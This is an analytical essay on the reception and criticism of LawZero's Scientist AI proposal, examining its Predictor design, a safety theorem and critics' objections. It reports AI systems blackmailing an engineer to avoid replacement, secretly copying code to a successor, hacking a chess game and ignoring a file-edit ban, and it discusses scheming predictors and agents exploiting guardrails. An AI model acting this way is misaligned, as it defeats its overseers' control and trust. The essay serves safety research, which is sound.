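# Reception and criticism of LawZero and the Scientist AI proposal

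## What LawZero proposes and why it was welcomed

LawZero is a nonprofit research organization in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched on 3 June 2025. It is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true and have no goals of its own. Bengio teaches at the Université de Montréal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. He turned to AI safety in 2023, which led him to start LawZero. The press received LawZero warmly, but specialists disagree over whether a trained predictor would stay free of goals, whether a system without goals could compete with the AI agents that companies sell, and whether a small nonprofit can produce results before those companies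 do.

LawZero is named after Isaac Asimov's zeroth law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm. In its launch release, LawZero (2025) reported a technical team of more than 15 researchers and listed its donors: the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving; Schmidt Sciences; and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The release doesn't include a funding total, but reporters put it at about US$30 million, for example in Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). A later essay, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, gives $40 million, probably the same amount in Canadian dollars. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, incubated the project.

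### Goals that nobody asked for

The program rests on a long paper from February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In it, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue, without equations, that the usual way of training AI models can give them goals that nobody chose. They worry about agents, which are systems that choose their outputs to bring about some outcome, and they trace the problem to two stages of training.

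In the first stage, a language model learns to continue human text, and so to imitate the people who wrote it. People want to stay alive, they want things from each other, and they sometimes lie to get them. A model that reproduces those habits well enough has, for practical purposes, acquired them. It could be dangerous without being any worse than a person, because ordinary human self-preservation would be a serious problem in a system that can run many copies of itself at once and pass information between them far faster than people can talk.

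The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for the results of its outputs. They may specify the wrong goal, since nobody has managed to define ethical behavior without leaving loopholes, and a capable enough system will find them. Even if the goal is right, the model may learn a different one that produces the same behavior during training and testing but makes it behave differently in use. Bengio and colleagues are especially concerned about reward tampering, in which a model that gained control of its own reward could reward itself indefinitely and would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. LawZero now uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behavior that results from training but that the designers never specified.

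Bengio cited experiments as evidence in his launch post, *Introducing LawZero*. Anthropic's Claude 4 had chosen to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, another model had secretly copied its code into the system that was to run its successor, and a third had hacked the computer when it was losing at chess. *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, TIME's story on the launch (Booth, 2025), objected that nearly all such results came from contrived tests that strongly encouraged the AI to misbehave. That is a fair objection to estimates of how often such behavior would occur, but a weaker one to the claim that training can produce it. Booth also reported a case from ordinary use, in which a coding agent from the startup Replit ignored an explicit instruction not to edit a file, then tried to talk the user into restoring its access after engineers cut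 it off.

### How the Predictor works

Scientist AI is supposed to avoid both sources of unwanted goals. The design has changed since February 2025, when Bengio and colleagues described a world model that produces theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The core of the current version, explained most clearly in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, is a neural network called the Predictor. It takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, it might return 0.05. An ordinary language model instead computes how likely each word is to come next, so a false sentence can still get a high probability.

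Most of the difference is in the training data, which LawZero plans to sort into two kinds of record. It would write direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results as factual statements, in a syntax of their own. It would write everything else as communication acts, which record who said what, where and when they said it, and whether they were making a claim (a greeting such as "Hello!" contains none). If they were, the claim's truth becomes a latent variable, which the Predictor never observes and has to infer because it would help explain what the Predictor does observe.

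A language model that is trained on enough text by people who say the Earth is flat learns to write as they do. The Predictor would have to explain why they wrote it. The summary of Robert Wiblin's April 2026 interview with Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast gives the intended answer, which is that the best explanation is a false belief, however many people hold it. Bengio compares this to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. The shape of the Earth is an easy case because plenty of measurements bear on it. On a question where the data are mostly testimony, the Predictor's answers would depend heavily on how well it judges which testimony is reliable.

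Bengio also hopes to solve an older problem in AI safety, eliciting latent knowledge. A language model may internally represent a statement as false and still output it, because the character it is playing would say it. The Predictor plays no character, so a user could ask directly which statements it represents as true and get an answer with an estimate of how far to trust it.

The Predictor would first be used as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail needs no goals to do this because it only makes a forecast. The Predictor's own answers go through a similar check. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The scaffold, which is ordinary, inspectable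 code around the Predictor, then obtains two more estimates from it: the probability of a harmful outcome if the user gets this answer, and the probability of the same outcome if the user gets none. The first minus the second is the risk that the answer adds. Releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the scaffold returns "no prediction". LawZero expects common chatbot jailbreaks to work poorly here, since the Predictor would treat an order to ignore all previous instructions only as a record that someone wrote those words, but it says this needs more study.

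In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also proposed using Scientist AI to suggest hypotheses and experiments to human scientists, and to help build still more capable AI without relying on agents.

### The supporters' case

Bengio's argument for funding this work starts with his distrust of how AI companies handle bad behavior in their models. When they find it, they try to train it away, or they add a monitor. He calls this a game of cat and mouse that gets harder as models improve, because better models can often detect when they are being tested. He told Wiblin that, with so much at stake and so much uncertainty, it would be foolish to put all the money into one approach, and that even a 1% chance that everyone dies is reason enough to try another.

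This is a strong case for funding something different, and it holds even if Scientist AI is unlikely to work. But it supports many other long shots equally well. Bengio and colleagues have a more specific reason for preferring Scientist AI. The Predictor's training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with experiments in which today's models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

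Supporters also want a monitor that is independent of the model it watches. Companies already use language models to check other language models, but if both had the same kind of training, the monitor may be as deceptive as the model it checks. A Scientist AI monitor would be trained on differently prepared data and for a different objective. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Iulian Serban, who directs the organization's research and development, called it "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. The argument applies better to the guardrail than to the agents that Bengio began to describe in 2026, in which a single model would serve as both agent and guardrail and answer different questions in each role.

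Another part of LawZero's appeal is its freedom from commercial pressure. At launch, LawZero said it was a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". Bengio thinks AI companies have the money to try a different approach but are too absorbed in staying competitive from month to month to give it their attention. Be Giant applies the point to Canada, arguing that a few American companies have been deciding the future of AI and that Canadians can now build a version that answers to public institutions. LawZero is no longer simply insulated from governments, however. Bengio told Booth on launch day that he wanted to bring governments into its governance, and by September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Canada and Germany had given it C$300 million.

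### What reporters wrote

The launch stories stayed close to Bengio's own account. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*, mostly relayed the launch post, adding some background on flattering chatbots and on models that recognize when they are being tested. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* condensed the press release and Bengio's remarks elsewhere. It added that many of the donors belong to the effective altruism movement, whose critics accuse it of dwelling on dramatic long-term risks and overlooking present ones such as bias.

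Of Booth, Nolan and The Decoder, Booth did the most independent work. Besides including the caveat about contrived tests, Booth compared LawZero's funding in the TIME story with the roughly $200 billion that technology giants had spent on AI the year before. Booth also pointed out that OpenAI had started as a nonprofit counterweight to profit-driven companies. Bengio replied that LawZero has the benefit of hindsight. But none of the three quoted anyone who doubted the plan.

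A week later, Chitizadeh (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, wrote in *Is it possible to build an 'honest AI'?* that Bengio was on the right track. Chitizadeh thought using AI to monitor AI might even be the only workable option, since people cannot check the more than a billion queries that ChatGPT and similar systems handle every day, but had practical reservations. LawZero had little money, large technology companies control most of the data it would need, and it was unclear how an honest AI, once built, would gain control over other developers' AI systems.

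In January 2026, coverage shifted from Bengio's warnings to his proposed solution. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reported for Fortune that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year and that he was now very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. LawZero announced a board the same day, chaired by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, and including the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The Gates Foundation had joined its backers. Goldman reported Bengio's admission that few researchers who work on catastrophic AI risk share his view, but quoted none of these researchers. They would have had little to examine, because the work behind his optimism was unpublished. In April Bengio told Wiblin that his optimism came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work, which he had not yet published. Wiblin, unusually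 among interviewers, said he was skeptical because he would expect the companies to be investing in this training if it made models more capable as well as more honest.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), published in the summer, presents a formal mathematical argument that training under certain conditions is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. LawZero acknowledged in its 2 July release that the argument rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

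Patriquin (2026), *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, a long profile for the Canadian business site The Logic, shows little of that caution. Patriquin wrote in the present tense that Scientist AI "isn't prone to sycophancy" and has no desire to preserve itself, but LawZero is still building the system and only hopes this will be true. The profile also misdescribes the training data as statements known to be true or false, with the flat Earth as a sample falsehood, whereas communication acts are meant to let contested claims go in without any such label. Patriquin is much better on the organization, where the reporting is first-hand. LawZero has about 40 staff, hopes to reach 100 within a year, and has not settled what it would eventually sell. Sam Ramadori, its executive director, said that if rivals' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, the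 office would open champagne. The profile quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in support, and a KPMG researcher on public distrust of AI, but no technical critic.

By autumn, news coverage had returned to Bengio's warnings. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) carried an AFP interview of 16 September, which led with his statement that humanity is losing control of AI and needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms. Be Giant's November essay is advocacy, and it claims much more than LawZero's own July release. It states without qualification that Scientist AI has no goals, no memory and no instinct to survive, and looks forward to the first working products in 2027.

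### Praise from a critic

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the original paper, concludes that the long-term plan cannot work and would be unsafe if it did, but supports carrying out the short-term plan. The essay interprets the short-term plan as fine-tuning an existing language model until it is good at working out what might go wrong with a user's request, which the essayist thinks would be useful and make AI safer to use. The essayist also liked how the paper describes risky systems by their intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (roughly, what they can do in the world). When another forum member was a little more pessimistic about these upsides, the essayist replied that the praise was sincere but had perhaps been given extra weight for the sake of even-handedness.

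The essayist likes the part of the program that relies least on Bengio's theory. LawZero has two experimental tracks, according to the summary of Wiblin's interview. In one, researchers train small models from scratch on the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. In the other, they fine-tune existing models to behave more like Scientist AI. Fine-tuning is quicker and could soon show whether honesty improves without a collapse in ability, but it gives up the mathematical guarantees, presumably because the model's early training consisted of imitating people. Someone could therefore want LawZero's first guardrail without believing any of the argument that a Predictor would have no goals.

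## Whether a predictor would stay free of goals

In 2025, commenters on the forum LessWrong criticized in detail the claim that a Predictor would have no goals. They were responding to a post in which Bengio and colleagues summarized their first paper. The most thorough critic liked the direction of the work but did not think it gave any assurance of safety. LawZero replied formally in 2026 with *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The paper answers some of the objections well, but its answer to the hardest one relies on an untested assumption.

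### The 2025 argument about agency

The 2025 paper used chess to distinguish agents from other systems. It said a chess-playing AI has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier, which sorts its inputs into categories, has none because it only learns to match what it observes. Raymond D objected that one could easily train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. Anyone who then plays the moves it rates highest has a chess player, though the model is the same and only the name for its outputs has changed. We therefore can't infer much about how a system will behave from the fact that it looks like a mere predictor from one point of view.

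The paper by Bengio and colleagues has 13 authors. Raymond D does not appear to be one of them, but the writer of the main reply probably is, because they open by describing the paper's arguments as "representative of Yoshua's views rather than mine". The reply is best read as one researcher's defense of the idea, separate from Bengio's own.

The reply treats agency as a matter of degree. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, if it measures them over a long period, if feedback between the system and the world is tight, and if the system's actions pass through much of the world before they affect the outcome. A system that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's stock price is at the top of this spectrum. If it becomes competent at all, it will almost certainly be a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning for today's language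 models is much lower. Scientist AI belongs at the bottom, with training that scores the outputs themselves and ignores what they cause. The defender conceded that an agent could still appear there by accident, but saw no reason to think this as likely as at the top.

This is a good answer to the chess example, but it proves less than LawZero needs. The first stage of training an ordinary language model is also near the bottom of the spectrum, since it compares each predicted word with the real text and ignores consequences. Yet Bengio blames this stage for giving models human drives. The defender mentioned a similar exception, training a model on the outputs of a powerful agent, and called it unrepresentative. But today's language models all start by learning to copy text by humans, who are also agents. LawZero's plan therefore also depends on successfully separating communication acts from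 facts.

Raymond D accepted that agency is a spectrum and guessed that LawZero's proposals would all make a system less agentic, but disagreed about how easily agents emerge. Raymond D argued that a system that learns to predict agents over long periods also learns how they could get what they want, and that some existing methods already train agents from records of past behavior alone. Raymond D also thought that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might apply the same knowledge to itself, and that most of the paper's safeguards would fail against superhuman ability.

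Another commenter pointed out that because agency is useful, a system without it may need more computing power to reach a given ability, such as being able to cure cancer. If more computing power also makes agency more likely, developers who have to reach that ability could lose some of the safety they gained from the training method. As an absurd example, the commenter described repeatedly choosing a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) at random until one network happens to predict well. This method doesn't reward outcomes, but the commenter doubted that anyone would think it safer. The net effect probably depends on the ability, and the commenter thought it might take experiments to find out.

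### Acting on an oracle's answers

Scientist AI resembles an older proposal called oracle AI, a powerful system that only answers questions. A common objection is that an oracle becomes an agent as soon as people act on its answers. One LessWrong commenter applied this to Scientist AI, writing that if you plan to run the experiments it suggests, "then it's an agent."

The defender replied that powerful agents are a concern because they choose their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. Suppose an investor always does the opposite of what a system recommends. An agent that wants the investor to sell a company's shares will recommend buying them. An oracle asked whether the company will make a profit this year should give the same answer however the investor plans to react. If the developers have built such an oracle, acting on its answers doesn't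 make it start choosing them for their effects.

That seems right for questions of fact, but it helps less when somebody asks for a plan. Another comment gave the example of asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installing it. A true answer to "which program would make this robot win?" is a program that makes the robot win, so the answer pushes the world toward the asker's goal even though the oracle has no goal of its own. The defender thought a single plan was much less worrying than scaffolding that connects the oracle to the world in a loop, which could produce dangerous agency the way long-horizon reinforcement learning can. Raymond D was less sure that developers could avoid this, because any consistent path from an oracle's outputs to the world might accidentally create some kind of agent.

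Raymond D also rejected the 2025 paper's statement that Scientist AI would have "no situational awareness", arguing that a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself. LawZero has in effect conceded this. In the 2026 design, the Predictor has to model its own published answers and learns to forecast what would happen if the system released a particular answer, so the design's safety doesn't depend on the Predictor being unaware of its place in the world.

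### Predictions that make themselves true

LawZero had good reason to include the Predictor's own answers in its model of the world, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose depositors trust the Predictor, and someone asks it whether their bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5%, they leave their money where it is and the risk stays at about 5%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw and the risk rises to about 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the Predictor publishes, and whatever does determine it may also determine whether the bank survives.

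*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the same problem with stock market forecasts. For the oracle to pick the prediction that is better for humanity, somebody would have to specify what is better, which oracles were meant to avoid. The post instead recommends an oracle that ignores the consequences of its prediction when choosing one. The oracle then treats the rest of the world as fixed, so only one prediction is valid.

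In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed that the Scientist AI make its predictions about an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no effect. A second copy could withhold predictions that might, for example, swing an election. But people want forecasts about the world they live in. If a bank's depositors are going to read a forecast about the bank, an estimate that assumes they won't may be badly wrong. Raymond D added that the method would fail if there were collusion.

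The 2026 version asks about the real world, with the answer in it. It treats the release of an answer as an intervention, a change that someone makes from outside, and looks for a probability q that is still the Predictor's estimate after the system has released it:

q = Q(y | x, release q)

Here Q is the Predictor, y is the statement and x is the context. In the bank example, both 5% and 90% satisfy the equation. If the equation has several solutions, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If it has none, the scaffold can take the value that comes closest to satisfying it.

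Someone still has to make the choice that *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warned about, by writing down which outcomes are better. But LawZero has moved that choice from the network's weights into code that people can read, which is an improvement.

### Consequence invariance

By 2026 Bengio was also describing the main idea differently. Wiblin had understood Scientist AI as a model like a weather forecaster, indifferent to what happens and unable to act. When he asked whether it was more compatible with agency than people had realized, Bengio said yes, and that his way of communicating it "could have been better." The formal argument accordingly concerns how training selects a Predictor, and it allows for larger systems that act.

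The central requirement for the Predictor is consequence invariance. Developers may not reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its answers on the world. This excludes reinforcement learning aimed at real-world results, as well as some less obvious practices. For example, developers usually save several versions of a model during training, and keeping the one whose forecasts proved most accurate after release would favor versions that make their own forecasts come true. Developers may still train the Predictor to forecast consequences and penalize it for forecasting them badly.

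*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also gives a mathematical version of consequence invariance, based on symmetry. If the possible futures are swapped around in a way that leaves the past and the probabilities given by the starting assumptions unchanged, a consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same answers once the questions are relabeled to match. The paper proves that the Bayesian posterior, which is the Predictor's training target, has this property.

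In one of its examples, a marker on a number line moves one step up or down each turn. The chance of a step up is whatever the Predictor publishes, as long as that lies between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range makes itself true. A Predictor with the goal of getting the marker to +10 could publish 75% whenever the marker was below +10 and 25% whenever it was above, and its forecasts would be perfectly accurate. But swapping up and down is an allowed swap in this example, so if the Predictor publishes 75% at −5, it has to publish 25% at +5, which pushes the marker away from +10.

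The same rule would not stop a Predictor from steering the marker to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 in place. In general, the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, which the paper calls "a critical caveat that we do not analyze". The requirement also applies to the training process, not to the trained Predictor, whose errors will almost certainly be lopsided. LawZero acknowledges that the requirement would be hard to verify from a system's behavior, and that the connection between the informal rule and the symmetry needs more work.

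### If the best predictor is an agent

Even perfect consequence invariance, which stops developers from rewarding a goal, might not stop a goal from arising alongside something they do reward. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, the LessWrong essay that supported LawZero's short-term plan, says that enough intelligence can lead to goal-directedness "trivially". This could happen because predicting a good chess player requires working out good moves, so training for accuracy may teach the network to plan. If the network came to use that ability for an aim of its own, it might predict honestly throughout training in order to be deployed, scoring as well as an honest network, and then slant its answers later.

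LawZero's first defense is to make the reasoning readable. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes plain-language statements relevant to a question, such as a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and uses those estimates in its final answer, so an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion should worsen the training score. If the evidence is a communication act, one of the statements has to be the claim itself. If the Predictor rated a hidden schemer as the best explanation for some of the data, the schemer should appear in the explanations, where people could see it.

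This is also Bengio's answer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, though he and his coauthors call it partial because it covers only what the network can express in sentences. A network could also have a hidden goal in internal representations that its explanations don't express. It might then produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. For that case LawZero relies on its second defense, a theorem about how rare such networks are.

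### The safety theorem

The theorem's definition of a dangerous Predictor starts with a harmful event H that developers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. They compare the odds of H if the system releases every answer that its guardrail allows with the odds if it never answers. The Predictor is dangerous if answering raises the natural logarithm of the odds by more than a margin they have set. For example, suppose H has a 1% chance if the system never answers and a 2% chance if it releases every allowed answer. The logarithm of the odds rises by about 0.7, so this Predictor is dangerous if the margin is 0.5 but not if it is 1.

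The definition ignores motive, so it covers cases where a Predictor causes H through either a hidden goal or a blind spot. But its probabilities come from the Bayesian posterior, so if the training data contain no sign of some hazard, a Predictor could meet this definition of safety and still cause harm.

Theorem 5.26 then puts a ceiling on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and the ceiling applies at every step of training:

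chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms depend on the loss, the score that training is designed to lower, which here measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior. LawZero sorts all possible Predictors into bands with nearly equal loss. R_shell is the share of dangerous Predictors in the worst band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band. If one in a billion Predictors in the worst band were dangerous, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

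The proof is short. In any band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so the dangerous share after training, averaged over all bands, is at most C_bad times R_shell. The theorem is correct, but the safety case depends on both numbers being small, and in practice nobody can compute either directly.

LawZero expects C_bad to be small because of consequence invariance. Training contains no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors, so it could favor them only if danger happened to correlate with something it does reward. The paper gives capability, coherence and fit to the data as examples of what might correlate with danger. But critics worry that capability does, in which case C_bad could be large even if training obeyed consequence invariance.

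R_shell is the share of dangerous networks you would get by choosing weights at random and keeping only networks with a certain loss. This way of choosing networks is essentially the absurd method from the comment about computing power in the 2025 discussion. The commenter offered it as something people would not consider safer, but LawZero's argument depends on it being extraordinarily safe.

### Many errors or one

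The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. To let a harmful plan through, the guardrail would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in the right places. In the paper's example, a guardrail fails to stop a mental-health chatbot from harming 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. By the paper's own account, the one-in-100 figure is made up, and the theorem does not assume independence.

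But the number is so small only if the errors are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster requires 20 errors and each has a 1 in 10 chance of occurring. If they are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. If one shared flaw causes all 20, such as a habit of treating any action labeled "maintenance" as harmless, the chance may be as high as 1 in 10. Shared flaws are normal in neural networks because they use the same weights to answer different questions, which lets them generalize but also leads them to repeat the same mistake many times.

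LawZero's partial answer is to require that training give substantial weight to questions about harm, so a flaw that distorted many of those answers should worsen the loss and put the Predictor in a different band. This would help most against broad flaws, because a flaw that affected only the few judgments a particular disaster depends on could have little effect on the overall loss. More generally, according to the paper's appendix, the sparsity can "collapse" if the dangerous errors lie in directions that many networks with a similar loss share.

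A simpler result does not depend on the assumption about C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match the posterior exactly, and so would be safe if the posterior were. This result still assumes that the risks from individually acceptable answers will not add up to an unacceptable total. Every real Predictor will also fall short of this limit, and the theorem is needed for those cases.

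LawZero suggests testing the theorem's assumptions by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would not prove that it is. The paper lists requirements for sorting the training data into facts and communication acts but does not yet give a finished algorithm. The theorem does not cover interactions between several Predictors, nor does it cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents, which LawZero had already excluded in its release.

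## Whether an AI without goals can be useful and competitive

A Predictor without goals could still fail if it is less useful than the AI agents that companies already sell. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, argues that no system does anything useful without an objective. The LessWrong essay on the 2025 paper argues that science requires action and that customers have shown they want agents. In 2026, Bengio responded mainly by proposing his own agent.

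### LeCun's case for explicit goals

In February 2026, by LeCun's account, Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, as idealized human scientists would. LeCun rejected this idea in a post reproduced on the blog page *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective," he wrote. He agrees with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but thinks this is because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommends what he calls objective-driven AI, systems that can only fulfill the goals people give them while obeying safety guardrails.

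"Objective" here could mean a training objective, the score that training is designed to improve. The Predictor has one, and so does a weather model, which is useful without having goals about the weather. If that is all LeCun means, Bengio can agree with him. LeCun's argument is stronger if he means an objective for choosing actions. To choose one action over another, a system needs some way of ranking the results. If the designers don't supply a ranking, the system may learn one from human text, and that ranking would be one that nobody chose or can easily inspect.

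Bengio accepts much of this. He too thinks AI systems get unwanted drives from imitating people, and the agent he described in April has explicit user and safety goals. As described, it closely resembles LeCun's design, since both predict an action's effects and then check them against a goal and a limit on harm.

LeCun and Bengio still differ over how firm that limit can be. LeCun wants systems that obey it by construction. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that designs promising complete certainty need a mathematical formula for harm, equal to 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. He said writing one is essentially impossible where people and society are involved. He was talking about other researchers' safe-by-design proposals, but the point also applies to LeCun's guardrails. Bengio would describe harm in ordinary language and have the Predictor estimate its probability. If the description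 is ambiguous, the estimate should move away from 0 and 1, and the scaffold would probably reject the action.

LeCun doesn't explain in his post how to build a guardrail that a system must obey, so I would not yet count obedience "by construction" as an advantage of that design.

### What observation cannot settle

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects on practical grounds that the best way to do science is usually to go looking for information, so a laboratory that forbids its AI to explore will always be behind those that allow it. It also makes a theoretical objection from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. It argues that nobody can work out which causal model is correct without either acting or making causal assumptions.

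Suppose X and Y each equal 1 in half of cases and match in 80% of cases. X may cause Y, or Y may cause X. Both explanations fit the observations equally well, but they imply different results if someone intervenes to set X.

| Explanation | Chance that Y is 1 when X happens to be 1 | Chance that Y is 1 when someone forces X to be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 80% |
| Y causes X | 80% | 50% |

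More observations don't help. If the Predictor starts by assigning the two explanations equal probability, it will still do so after a million observations. It should then estimate a 65% chance that Y would be 1 if someone forced X to be 1. That is the right estimate given the data, but the true figure is 80% if X causes Y and 50% if it doesn't. An experiment would quickly show which explanation is right. If someone forced X to be 1 twenty times and Y was 1 in sixteen of them, the odds would be about 47 to 1 that X causes Y.

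A commenter replied that causal assumptions are easier to obtain than the essay suggests, because causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they describe one thing as causing another. The essayist answered that an AI relying on human descriptions would be "a knowledge indexing AI" and not a scientist, and that knowing causes come first wouldn't solve much.

Bengio's better reply is that the training data can include experiments. The Predictor doesn't have to force X itself if it has a reliable record of someone else doing so. He would also train it on trajectories, which are records of what an agent did, what it observed and what followed. These could come from any agent. The essay's claim that the problem remains however much data the model gets is true only if the data include neither records of interventions nor the assumptions needed to do without them.

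Some questions will need experiments that nobody has run. Bengio would have the Predictor estimate each experiment's information gain, the amount by which it is expected to reduce uncertainty. In the example, settling which explanation is right takes one bit of information. Another passive observation is expected to provide none, and the first forced trial about 0.07 bits. A human scientist, or an agent built around the Predictor, could then run the most informative experiment that the guardrail classifies as safe.

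The Predictor can learn about causes without acting, but it may learn more slowly than its competitors. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can try something, see the result and adjust, many thousands of times. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows the larger system to search databases, run simulations and execute code, but the Predictor can use the results only as context for the current question. Outcomes observed after release can be added to the dataset for a later training run. Bengio acknowledged that the system would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from new experience, and he hopes to use other researchers' advances in continual learning.

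Wiblin pressed Bengio on practical skill. A year or two earlier, AI models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and fixing this took a lot of extra training. Bengio would train Scientist AI on recordings of agents at work. But the best recordings may well come from agents trained by reinforcement learning, the method he wants to avoid. They also show those agents' mistakes, which may differ from the ones a new agent would make. It seems quite possible that Scientist AI would be good at science but mediocre at office work.

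### From predictor to agent

Much of the demand for AI is for office work. A business that wants its accounts reconciled has limited use for the probabilities of statements about them. According to Wiblin's episode summary, the biggest practical objection until recently was that "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn't one."

Bengio's presentation of the proposal changed over a few months. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), a talk he gave in November, was about completely separating goals from an understanding of the world, on the model of the laws of physics. By January 2026, he was describing an honest core on which developers could build more capable systems, according to Goldman's article in Fortune. In April he told Wiblin that his earlier talks had focused heavily on safe oracles, and that the next step after the guardrail was an "agentic Scientist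 AI". Some coverage continued to describe only the guardrail. In July, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented a non-agentic system for watching and blocking other models, which fairly described what LawZero had published by then.

To make the agent, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability that each possible action will achieve the user's goal and the probability that it will meet a safety goal. Suppose an office wants to free up space on a full server and will accept at most a 1% chance of harm. Deleting every log file has a 99% chance of freeing enough space but a 10% chance of destroying something important. Compressing the old logs has a 90% chance of working and a 0.1% chance of harm, so the agent compresses them. The Predictor doesn't need a goal of its own because the user supplies the goal and the scaffold chooses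 the action.

An agent searching for the best action can also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000 and the agent considers 50,000 harmful actions, the guardrail will approve about 50 of them. The agent will then choose a harmful action if any of those 50 achieves the user's goal better than every safe action does.

Bengio knows about this problem and compares it to jailbreaking. He called a completely adversarial contest hopeless because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as a single network, and not optimizing the agent's choices where the guardrail's answers are uncertain.

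This should help with mistakes that the network marks as uncertain. It would help less with confident mistakes, and sharing a network could make those worse, since the same flaw might lead the network to favor a bad action and rate it as safe. Bengio said the uncertainty estimates don't need hard guarantees of their own because the main protection is mathematical. But LawZero's safety theorem doesn't cover agents, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the selection pressure its design is meant to exclude.

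Bengio has largely conceded the critics' point about usefulness. Wiblin recalled that people used to object to the plan because an oracle would be too easy to turn into an agent, and Bengio now proposes to do that himself. What remains of the original idea is LawZero's claim that the goals should be in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code", where people can read them, instead of hidden in the network's weights. I think this is a more useful proposal than an AI that only answers questions. It is also harder to defend, because an agent can pursue a readable goal in a harmful way.

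An older criticism, made in the LessWrong essay, is that a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer might produce a plan that involves building an agent to do it. In the 2026 design, such a plan would first have to pass the guardrail, so the strength of the criticism depends on how well the guardrail estimates harm.

### Would it be more capable?

Bengio also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model given the same data and computing power.

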